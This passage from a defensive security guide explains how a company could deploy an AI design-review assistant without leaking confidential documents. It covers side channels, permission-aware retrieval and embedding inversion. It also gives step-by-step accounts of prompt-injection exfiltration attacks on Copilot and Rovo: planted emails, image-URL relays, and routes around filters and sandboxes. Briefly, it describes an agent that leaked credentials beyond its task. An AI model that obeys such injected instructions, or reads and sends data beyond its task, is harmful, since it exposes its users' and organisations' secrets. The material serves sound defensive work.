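Fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic. None of the fixes removes the leak, but McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably makes it impractical to exploit with current techniques. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025. Other providers declined or never replied.

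Assistants that call a model many times may leak more. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten tasks, including fixing bugs and analysing contracts, a team of AI agents was doing. They were right up to 90.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For single questions, they picked the right category out of six 76.7% of the time. But they ran open models on their own server and gave the classifier examples of every category in advance, so an observer of real traffic would probably do worse. The test also doesn't measure the effect of fixes that providers have deployed.

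Larkmoor can turn off streaming, which is easier than padding. Its assistant files findings in a tracker, so nobody needs to watch the text appear. When each reply arrives in one piece, an observer can see roughly how long the reply is and how long it took, but not the individual tokens.

### Caches shared between customers

The second leak is to the provider's other customers. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. Many services cache these results and reuse them when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text, so the later reply starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text, and learn from how soon the reply starts whether someone else recently sent the same opening.

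Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used this to reconstruct whole prompts. The serving software they tested gives priority to requests that match its cache, so their attack sends several guesses for the next token, observes which one the server handles first, and repeats the process for the following token. The attack recovered all or part of 95% of prompts on average without background knowledge, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and only had to find what the user had filled in. In one case it took 60 requests to recover a user's sex, age, weight and height.

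Wu and colleagues ran these tests on one GPU with Llama2-13B, a small, old model, and simulated the other users. They didn't attack a public cloud, where an attacker's guess may reach a different machine from the one that holds the victim's cache. The attack also worked less well once more than 200 users filled the GPU's memory.

Design documents are harder targets than these prompts. The attacker has to guess every token in order, and unusual words take many requests. One word took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. Each of Larkmoor's requests also starts with its system prompt, which an outsider would have to guess before reaching the refund design. A former employee who remembers that prompt and the company's document template would have a much better chance.

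Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, audited 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found that seven shared caches across all customers. They sent 5,000-token prompts of random letters from one account, then timed replies to prompts with the same opening sent from another. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for its embedding model; GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation. The embedding model's cache matters for retrieval because Larkmoor would send every passage of its 3,000 documents to an embedding model. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the findings.

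The problem has since reappeared in gateways, services that forward many customers' requests to providers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that if a gateway sends everything through one provider account, the provider treats all the gateway's customers as one customer. The researchers didn't need to time the responses, because the provider reports how many input tokens came from the cache. None of the five open-source gateways they tested gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and all five leaked when customers shared one.

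Researchers found leaks between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested at OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway. They recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text on one live route. In most cases, an attacker could only confirm that someone had recently sent a text the attacker already had.

The gateway can fix this by adding each customer's own label to the part of the prompt that the cache compares. Sun and colleagues estimate that this raises costs by 1.7–2.5% if the label comes after the public instructions that many customers share. Larkmoor can avoid the problem by buying directly from the provider.

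Larkmoor should also separate the assistant from the AI tools its other 592 engineers use, because those engineers could probe a cache shared across the company. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, but only by organisation when customers reach its models through Amazon or Google. Larkmoor would need the same separation for a model on its own machines, since common serving software also shares caches between users.

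### Removing names and secrets first

Larkmoor could also remove sensitive details before it sends a document. This works well for passwords, access tokens and encryption keys, which shouldn't be in a design document and aren't needed for a review, and which a thief could use immediately. Software can find most of them by their format and replace each with a marker that shows what kind of secret was removed, so the reviewer can still report a password in the document as a finding.

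Replacing names offers limited protection. Larkmoor could change the bank's name to "Bank A" and each internal server's name to a number, and the assistant could still analyse the refund design, but a thief could see the missing manager check just as clearly. The provider also knows whose account sent the request, so hiding the company's name achieves little.

Removing more would damage the review, because the assistant needs the names and versions of outside software to look up their known flaws. Each system also needs the same placeholder in every document, or the assistant can't detect when two designs rely on conflicting assumptions about, for example, the payments database. But consistent placeholders also let someone who collects enough documents reconstruct the whole architecture. Diagrams need separate treatment, because a program that redacts text may miss a server name inside an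 image.

Larkmoor should therefore remove secrets and customers' personal data from every document, whichever arrangement it chooses. It shouldn't treat a document as less sensitive just because the names are gone.

### The cost of running a model in-house

Memory is a large part of the cost. A model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs about 500 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. The GPUs in Pouryousef and colleagues' server have 95.8 gigabytes each, so the parameters alone would need six of them. The model also needs memory for its cache, which Wu and colleagues put at roughly one megabyte per token. A 50,000-token context would therefore need another 50 gigabytes, though newer models need much less.

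Eight reviewers would leave such a machine idle most of the time, whereas a provider can use that time to serve other customers. Larkmoor would also need staff to install updates, deal with failures and check that nobody has tampered with the model files. Renting GPUs by the hour in its own cloud account avoids the purchase but not most of this work.

For this money Larkmoor gets a somewhat weaker model, because in late 2026 the best downloadable models are some months behind the best hosted ones. The gap is small for routine reviews. Most of JPMorgan Chase's experts found Auspex useful even on GPT-4-Turbo, and today's best downloadable models are far stronger. The gap can be smaller still if Larkmoor won't accept 30 days of storage, since it should then compare the downloadable model with the best hosted model available without that storage.

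The gap probably matters most for subtle flaws, such as those that depend on how three systems interact. Larkmoor can test this by giving both models 20 old designs whose flaws it has already repaired and counting the flaws each model misses. If the downloadable model misses many more, a human reviewer will have to spend more time on the designs it handles.

### Larkmoor's choice

Larkmoor sorts its material into three levels, according to the damage a thief could do with it.

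| Level | Material | Where the model runs | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Designs of internal tools that handle no payments; designs already described in public documentation | A provider's standard service | No training on the data; secrets removed |
| Medium | The refund service and most other designs | A provider's no-retention service | Direct contract; separate account; streaming off; search index kept at Larkmoor |
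| High | Systems that store card numbers or encryption keys, about 200 documents; the findings tracker | Larkmoor's own isolated machines | Downloadable model; no web access; more human review |

Larkmoor could use the no-retention service for the low level too, instead of the standard service, and then it wouldn't have to sort documents into two groups. The standard service is useful mainly when the model Larkmoor wants isn't available without retention.

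At the high level, a company whose payment systems already run in a cloud account could reasonably run the model there too, with confidential computing turned on. The cloud company can already observe those systems running, so the systems' design documents would reveal less to it than to a new provider.

The assistant reads the tracker during every review, so running a medium-level review entirely on the hosted model would send parts of the tracker to the provider. Larkmoor therefore has the hosted model read the refund design and draft findings, while the model on its own machines compares the drafts with the tracker and files any new findings. If a review of the refund service needs a passage from one of the 200 high-level documents, the whole review moves to the isolated machines.

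## Limiting which documents the assistant can reach

The assistant should search only documents that the person asking may read and that the current review needs. The search software has to enforce both limits, because language models don't do so reliably. Larkmoor keeps its search index in-house, which limits what a provider can see but not what the assistant can find for that person. The index needs as much protection as the documents, since someone who steals it can recover some of their text.

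### One powerful account or the asker's permissions

Suppose Larkmoor lets engineers outside the security team use the assistant to check their own designs before a review. One engineer on the refund team is allowed to read 120 of the 3,000 design documents.

The easiest way to connect the assistant is through a single service account that can open the whole store. Every search then comes from that account, whoever typed the question, so the store can't apply the engineer's own access limits. The engineer can get answers from 25 times as many documents as before, without any change in permissions.

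In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 synthetic documents from finance, engineering and legal departments into a shared system. They then sent 300 queries in which a member of one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, because search ranks passages by relevance and the forbidden ones were often the most relevant. With a check, none did, and each search took about 19 milliseconds longer. The check also worked against 90 queries that contained prompt injections, because the forbidden passages never reached the model.

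The best argument for the powerful account is that the assistant would find more flaws with it. A weakness in the refund service may depend on the design of the payments database, which the refund engineer can't read. An assistant limited to the engineer's permissions would miss the weakness and give no sign that its review was incomplete. Larkmoor should accept that risk for engineers' own checks and leave the full review to the security team, whose members are allowed to read almost everything.

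But when a reviewer has broad permissions, a malicious ticket could direct the assistant to any document the reviewer can open. Larkmoor therefore also limits each review to a scope, the set of documents the assistant can search. For a review of the refund service, the scope is the 120 documents that belong to the project and the systems it connects to, even if the reviewer who starts it can open more. To widen the scope, the reviewer has to press a button that the model can't operate. Scheduled reviews run under an account with the same scope.

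### Permission-aware search

A search that respects permissions works in four steps:

1. The indexing software copies each document's list of permitted users and groups, and attaches it to every passage from that document. If it can't read the list, it leaves the document out.
2. When someone asks a question, the assistant's software takes their identity from the login and passes it to the search.
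3. The search excludes every passage that the person may not read or that lies outside the review's scope, then ranks the rest.
4. The software checks the top passages against the document store's current permissions before it adds them to the context.

With the scope S added to Arceo and Narsing's formula, the permitted results are:

{d ∈ S : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here q is the question, u the user, d a document, θ the minimum relevance, and P the permission rule.

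The identity in step 2 must not come from the model. In Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, the customer's software passes the user's email address, and the search applies that user's permissions. If the model could fill in the address, text in a ticket could lead it to enter a reviewer's address.

Many systems search everything first and remove forbidden passages afterwards, which is easier to build. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defences for retrieval systems, cites a test in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The figure probably counts text that left the store rather than text that a user read, but a single bug in the later filter would be enough to show that text to users.

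Late filtering also loses documents that the user is allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing's search fetched a few candidate passages and then removed the forbidden ones. With 100 passages in the index, it found all the relevant permitted ones, but with 50,000 it found only 0.2% of them, because other departments' passages had filled nearly all the candidate slots. In a security review, losing those passages could cause the assistant to miss threats.

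A filter that removes forbidden records after a search can leak information through timing, even if it works perfectly. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) attacked PostgreSQL, a widely used database, by posing as a doctor allowed to see only one clinic's patients. Queries took slightly longer when they matched a hidden record. By searching for records within a range of numbers and repeatedly halving the range, they recovered 99.99% of a million social security numbers in two and a half hours. They also recovered approximate text from hidden documents in two common text-search systems, using relevance scores instead of timing.

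An engineer who can only talk to the assistant would struggle to carry out this attack, since it took 40 million precise queries and the model's own delay would make the timing harder to measure. Someone with direct access to the search database could do it. Espiritu and Cash stopped the PostgreSQL attack by sorting the index by clinic and rewriting the permission rule so the database could use that order. The attacker's guesses were then right about half the time, no better than chance.

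Larkmoor could instead describe the access rules to the model and let it apply them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents often failed to recognise that they needed authorisation before opening a record. A checklist of what to verify raised their scores on such tasks to 97.2–100%. That is high for a model but too low for access control, and a prompt injection might make the model ignore the checklist. In *ARBITER* (2025), a language model that filtered documents by the user's role was right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple fixed filter scored higher in the same study.

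*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a separate index for the most sensitive material. Larkmoor keeps its 200 high-level documents in a separate index on the isolated machines, so a faulty filter in the main index can't expose them. A separate index for every project would be less practical, because many projects share documents and each index would need its own copy. A search filter can't stop a model from revealing text it memorised during training.

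### Withdrawn access and deleted documents

Copied permissions go out of date. If an engineer leaves the refund team at 10 a.m. and the index next copies permissions at 2 a.m., the engineer can search the refund design for another 16 hours. Group memberships can also be out of date, since Bedrock works them out from the data it last copied.

The live check in step 4 closes this gap. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes the same approach, in which the service filters by copied permissions and then asks Google Drive for the user's current ones before it answers. The live check can only remove passages, so someone who has just gained access must wait until the permissions are next copied, which is only an inconvenience. Microsoft also offers a way to query its SharePoint document store directly, so there are no copied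 permissions to go out of date.

Copying can fail in less obvious ways. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the search may not enforce permission entries beyond a limit of 1,000 per SharePoint file. Larkmoor can stay under such limits by granting access to groups instead of individuals. It should also check what the index holds. AWS added a tool for this to Bedrock in September 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support*, 2026).

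Deleting a document may not remove it from the index either. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a common database for embeddings. Searches no longer returned the records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. A backup would preserve them even longer. The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion. They recovered nothing after doing this, but it works only if no copy of the key survives.

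### Findings that combine sources

A finding can reveal the contents of a document that its reader isn't allowed to open. Suppose a reviewer asks about refund limits, and the assistant reports that the refund program never checks for a manager and that the payments database accepts any request the program sends. The second fact comes from the database's design document. If the finding has the same permissions as the refund project, the whole refund team learns that fact, even though every search followed the access rules.

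Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes a strict rule for text derived from several sources:

readers(finding) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

A person may read a result only if they are permitted to read every source used to produce it. This rule is part of a wider system that labels each stored item with its permitted readers. Liu tested the system on 10,000 simulated histories of conversations with a personal assistant. No forbidden items appeared in any of 200,000 contexts, whereas they appeared in 82% of contexts when the search had no such limits.

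That guarantee depends on a complete record of the sources. Larkmoor's software should therefore count every passage in the context as a source, including those the model doesn't cite, because the model may have used them anyway. But a finding based on 20 passages from six projects may then have no permitted readers outside the security team, which would prevent the refund team from reading about a flaw it needs to repair.

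Liu's system also allows separate items for separate audiences and lets an authorised person release a specific item. At Larkmoor, a reviewer splits the finding so that the refund team gets the part about the missing manager check and the database team gets the rest. If the two parts make no sense separately, the reviewer can release the whole finding to named engineers.

Notifications can also reveal findings to people who shouldn't see them. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes agents that check the permissions of the account they run under, then post the answer in a channel where other people have fewer permissions. Larkmoor's tracker can avoid this by sending a link instead of the finding's text.

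### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot fault

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a document or email. A label can stop an AI tool from processing a document even for a user who has permission to read it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test of this restriction in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When asked about a fictitious project, Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the contents because of the label.

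In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where customers had set up rules to prevent it. Microsoft blamed a code error, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

Customers reported the fault on 21 January, but it may have started earlier. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, according to *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*. By 18 February it said the fix had reached customers worldwide. The fault lasted about two weeks or more, and close to a month for the customers who got the fix last.

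Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. Microsoft's point is fair, since people could generally already read their own sent mail and drafts, but the objection matters more for Larkmoor, which would use a "high" label to keep text away from its provider. A similar fault would send the design of the card-number database to the provider, even if the reviewer who asked was entitled to read it.

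Larkmoor should therefore use labels to sort documents into separate indexes, rather than rely on labels as the only barrier within one index. The hosted model has no connection to the isolated index, so it can't retrieve a high-level document from there even if the software ignores the label. An unlabeled document stays out of the main index until someone classifies it.

### Reconstructing text from embeddings

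Storing the passages apart from their embeddings would stop a thief from reading the text directly from a stolen index, but embeddings preserve enough meaning to reconstruct some of it.

Vec2Text, published in 2023, showed how. One model guesses the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker computes the guess's own embedding, and a second model uses the difference between the two to correct the guess. Each round can be written as:

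xₜ₊₁ = C(e, φ(xₜ), xₜ)

Here e is the stolen embedding, xₜ the current guess, φ the embedding model, and C the correcting model. In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, repeated the attack on newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five GPUs. The rates are lower than in 2023, but this isn't evidence that newer embeddings are safer, because the texts and settings also differed.

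Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 attack that needs a few leaked embeddings and the ability to query the victim's embedding model. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no training and no leaked pairs of text and embedding.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Material | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vec2Text, 2023 | Stolen embeddings; use of the same embedding model | 32-token texts | 92% exactly, at best |
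| Elaasar and Lopes, 2026 | The same | 60–80 characters | 24.5% or 47.4% exactly, depending on the topic |
| Chakraborttii and colleagues, 2026 | The index files or a backup | 98 deleted biographies | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Three questions to the assistant | Wikipedia articles and scientific papers | 48.3% of hidden facts |

Design documents are probably harder to reconstruct than these texts. Their passages are often several hundred characters long, and Elaasar and Lopes recovered short pieces of code much less accurately than prose. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of shorthand. But that study used a ready-made attack model, and a determined thief could train one on technical writing. Even a rough reconstruction could reveal that the refund service relies on the web form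 to check for a manager.

Adding random noise to the embeddings may not protect them, because *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that removes the noise first. Encryption that keeps the index searchable looks better. In one test that Liu and colleagues cite, it cut the overlap between reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. The simplest measure for Larkmoor is to give the index the same access restrictions and encryption as the documents, including in backups. Restricting write access matters too, because anyone who has it can plant documents in the index.

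### Drawing documents out by questioning

An attacker who can't reach the index files may still be able to question the assistant. According to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), each question has to make the search return a passage the attacker hasn't seen and make the model repeat it. *SNAPRAG* (2026) describes an attack that needs only ordinary access to the assistant. The attacker doesn't know which models the assistant uses or what its documents are about, and generates the questions on their own computer by altering words.

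Blocking long quotations doesn't stop a model from revealing confidential facts, because it can paraphrase them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models without protection copied 20-token stretches of protected text in 64.1–89.1% of cases. A filter that removed copied phrases cut this to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model and 31.7% from another.

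Permission-aware search limits a leak to documents the person asking is allowed to read. The refund engineer could extract at most the 120 documents they could already open one by one. An intruder with a reviewer's account could get much more, but would have to start a new review for each project because each review is scoped to one. A daily limit on reviews per person would slow the intruder further and barely inconvenience the eight reviewers.

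### Passwords and keys in indexed files

An assistant can leak a password without any attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant collected the computer's environment variables, settings that often include credentials, and leaked live passwords. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. This is a single case, but the cause, an assistant that could read far more than its task required, is ordinary.

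Larkmoor already removes secrets before it sends text to a provider. It should also remove them before indexing, so that neither the stored passages nor the embeddings contain them. It should apply the same check to suppliers' attachments and to the findings, since a finding about an exposed password may quote the password.

Software that looks for the typical format of a key will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Larkmoor therefore indexes design documents but not configuration files, where such passwords are common. When the software finds a secret that still works, the system's owner has to replace it, because the original document, its older versions and the backups still contain it.

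## Closing the routes by which documents can leave

Limiting a refund review to 120 documents reduces what a thief could get, but the assistant can still open those documents after it reads a malicious ticket. Larkmoor must therefore also close the routes by which text can leave, including the assistant's own tools and the browser that displays its answers. The safest arrangement is to give the assistant no internet access. Larkmoor can do this fairly easily by keeping its own copy of the public documentation that the assistant looks up.

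### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate outward. Larkmoor's assistant meets all three, because it reads design documents, reads customers' tickets and opens web pages.

Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. Without private data, the model may obey a malicious ticket but has nothing worth sending. Without untrusted text, no outsider can give it the instruction. Without a way out, it cannot send the attacker what it has read. This protection does not depend on the model or a filter recognising the attack, which nobody can yet guarantee. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of injections. At that rate, if each malicious ticket had an independent 5% chance of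 getting through, an attacker who sent 14 would have about a 51% chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

Larkmoor can't cut off the assistant's access to private data, since reading it is the assistant's job. It could stop the assistant from reading tickets, which would remove the most exposed source, but 600 engineers and several suppliers could still write to the design documents. That leaves outward communication as the condition to remove.

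Willison lists 14 demonstrations of this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, against products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

The conditions can be hard to spot in a list of tools. GitHub's connector for AI assistants met all three by itself, because it could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes. Two sessions can also meet them together. If one session writes a summary of the refund design to a file and another session with web access reads that file, the design can still get out.

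Whether a route leads outward also depends on the attacker. An engineer outside the security team could obtain confidential details from a tracker entry they can open, which is one reason to limit each finding to people who may read all its sources. Closing every outward route prevents theft, but an attacker can still manipulate the assistant into downgrading a finding.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee didn't need to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and Copilot would follow the instructions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia,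 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's protections.

The search put outside email into the same context as internal files and relied on later protections to deal with anything harmful. A short email would have matched only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many workplace topics. A search that splits text into passages would then probably find a passage close to whatever the employee asked. An attacker could do the same with customers' tickets at Larkmoor.

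Microsoft had a classifier meant to block prompt injections before they reached the model. Such a classifier works only if injections look different from ordinary mail. The researchers' email was written like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, so that an attacker couldn't have it put confidential data into a link's address and wait for someone to click. The filter was apparently written for only one link notation, but Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, has several. The filter missed links in some of the other notations, and it missed images written the same way. Images are more dangerous than links because the browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, and that request sends the data without anyone clicking.

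The browser also enforced a content security policy, Microsoft's list of sites from which a page may load images. The list had more than two dozen entries, mostly Microsoft's own services, and the protection depended on those sites not passing data on. But one listed service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch any address that appeared in a request, so it passed the data on to the researchers' server. The researchers had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, but that one worked only if the employee accepted an invitation.

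The employee could have found the strange email through Copilot's references to its sources, but Copilot left it out, following instructions in the email itself.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection could take data from a product in use, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's 14 earlier examples. EchoLeak was new because the victim didn't have to click anything or point Copilot at the malicious text.

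As far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, so companies that used Copilot had to wait for Microsoft to fix the flaw. Larkmoor runs its own search and display software, so it can set these protections itself, but it also has to find its own mistakes.

### Rovo and the web search switch

An assistant that can open web pages gives an attacker a simpler route than images. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2026, describes an attack on Rovo, the AI assistant that Atlassian builds into Confluence and its Jira ticket tracker. A user uploads a file that contains a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo collects tickets and wiki pages, then opens an address on the attacker's website with their contents attached. The website's log records the full address, including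 the data. Rovo doesn't ask for approval. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggested ticket changes and no sign of the theft.

Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the attack worked even with it off. Rovo has one tool for searching the web and another for opening the results, and the setting removed only the search tool. The attacker did not need a search because the hidden instruction already contained the address.

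Rovo could still open web pages with the switch turned off, though an administrator would reasonably think it couldn't. An administrator can test for this by asking the assistant to open a page on a server the company controls, then checking the server's log for the request. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which would have given documents a second way out even without the page-opening tool.

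PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and opened a case but sent nothing further in more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

### Three disclosures about Copilot in 2026

After Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, researchers published five more attacks on its Copilot products in 2026, under the names SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak.

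*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's text already filled in as the question. Copilot treated the text as the user's request, searched the user's mail and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft neutralised images only once an answer was complete, but Copilot displayed answers as it wrote them, so the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted sites, and Bing's search-by-image function then fetched the attacker's address.

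Larkmoor treats its reviewers' questions as trusted text, but if a link fills in the question, someone other than the reviewer may have written it. Its assistant should accept questions only from the page where reviewers type them.

The severity ratings for SearchLeak vary. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports a rating of 10 out of 10, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 6.5 and the US vulnerability database's as 7.5. Microsoft scored it lower because the attack needs the user to click a link. That is a weak safeguard, because the link is a real Microsoft one that people have little reason to distrust.

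CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The security company Varonis, which also found SearchLeak, discovered the flaw by asking Copilot why it refused certain requests. Each explanation revealed a little more about the protections, as Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* recount. The finished attack used a link that filled in a question and submitted it automatically. If the user had connected Gmail or Google Drive, Copilot could search those too. According to Hart's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026), the data left through Copilot's own tool for fetching web pages, and the business version was unaffected. Microsoft learned of the flaw in December 2025 and took about eight months to fix it.

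The team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on 3 December 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel. Like EchoLeak, they start with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the user asks an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three routes out:

- Copilot put data into an image address, and Bing relayed it.
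- Copilot saved an Office document or PDF that contained a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and followed the link.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly. Copilot runs Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction.

SearchLeak had already used Bing as its relay. Either Microsoft's June fix left that relay open or the researchers found another way to use Bing.

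| Attack | What the user does | Route out | Microsoft's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SearchLeak | Clicks a Microsoft link | Image, relayed by Bing | Early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Clicks a link to Copilot | Tool for fetching web pages | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Asks an ordinary question | Program run in the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Asks an ordinary question | Link in a saved document | 11 November 2026 |
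| ReLeak, images | Asks an ordinary question | Image, relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Nobody has reported a real theft by any of these routes. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no active exploitation of SearchLeak, Varonis found no evidence of abuse of CoSnitch, and Cato knows of none for ReLeak. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have seen few signs of a theft. The discoverers sell AI security products, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger, but Microsoft fixed all of these flaws, so it evidently thought they were real.

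Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft took at least four weeks to close the code route and at least 12 to close the image route. During that time customers were exposed without knowing it. A company that buys its review assistant should ask whether it can switch off the assistant's outward communication without waiting for the vendor.

### How much fits in one web address

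Watching for unusually large transfers, as companies often do to detect theft, works poorly here because the most valuable information a review assistant handles is short. In Taler's demonstration, a single address carried the title of an email, including a security code.

A 20-character password takes up 20 characters of an address, or 60 if each character has to be encoded as three. A finding isn't much longer. Take this one about the refund service: "The refund program never checks that the user is a manager, so a clerk can approve any refund." It has 94 characters. An address can't contain spaces, so each of the 17 spaces becomes a three-character code, as does the comma:

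94 + (17 + 1) × 2 = 130 characters

Web servers commonly accept addresses of 2,000 characters or more. If the attacker's site name takes up 50, one address can hold 1,950 ÷ 130 = 15 findings of 130 characters each. One-line versions of all 400 findings in Larkmoor's tracker would fit in 27 addresses and total about 52 kilobytes, less than many photographs on a web page.

Limiting the pages per review makes it harder to steal whole documents. If the 3,000 design documents average 10,000 characters each, sending them all would take more than 15,000 web addresses, even without encoding. But a limit of 20 pages per review would still let 300 one-line findings through, and only a limit of zero would protect a password. Alerts on outbound traffic have a similar weakness, since one short request looks much like any other.

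### Removing tools and restricting addresses

Removing tools that the assistant doesn't need is the easiest and most reliable control. Larkmoor's assistant has no reason to run programs, send email or create Office documents, so it shouldn't have tools for those tasks. The ability to open web pages is harder to give up because reviews depend on public documentation.

Rovo shows that removing tools can fail when a setting covers only some of them, so Larkmoor should work from the list of tools its software actually offers the model. It also has to check for tools on the provider's side, because some providers offer web search and code execution that run on their own machines, where Larkmoor's firewall can't block them. Larkmoor has to leave these tools out of every request and, ideally, disable them for the whole account.

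If the assistant must open web pages, its software can refuse any address that the model composed. PromptArmor points out that Rovo had no such protection. The assistant's software keeps a list of addresses that a reviewer typed or a search engine returned, and opens a page only if the requested address exactly matches one on the list. An attacker's address with part of the refund design added to the end would not match. This is less convenient, because a model that has found version 3 of a manual can't open version 4 by guessing its address.

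The rule is weaker if the list also includes links found on web pages, because an attacker can prepare many links in advance and have the model choose among them. Each choice conveys information. If the model opens k pages from a set of N prepared addresses, it can send up to

k × log₂ N bits

With 64 addresses, each page conveys 6 bits, enough for one character from an alphabet of 64, so a 20-character password would take 20 pages. This is slow and needs a model that follows instructions very closely, but it means exact matching doesn't close the route completely.

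### Displaying answers without loading anything

Even an assistant with no tools can leak data through the screen that shows its answers. Larkmoor's isolated machines have no internet connection, but the browsers in which people read the findings do. If a finding contains an image address with confidential text in it, a reviewer's browser could send out that text when it tries to load the image.

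EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past software that tried to remove dangerous links or images from an answer. A safer design treats the whole answer as plain text and lets the display software add only a few harmless kinds of formatting, such as headings and tables. An image address then appears on the screen as text, however it is written.

Taler recommends cleaning an answer when it is displayed. Larkmoor has already turned off streaming to hide token sizes, so its software can process the complete answer before a browser receives any of it.

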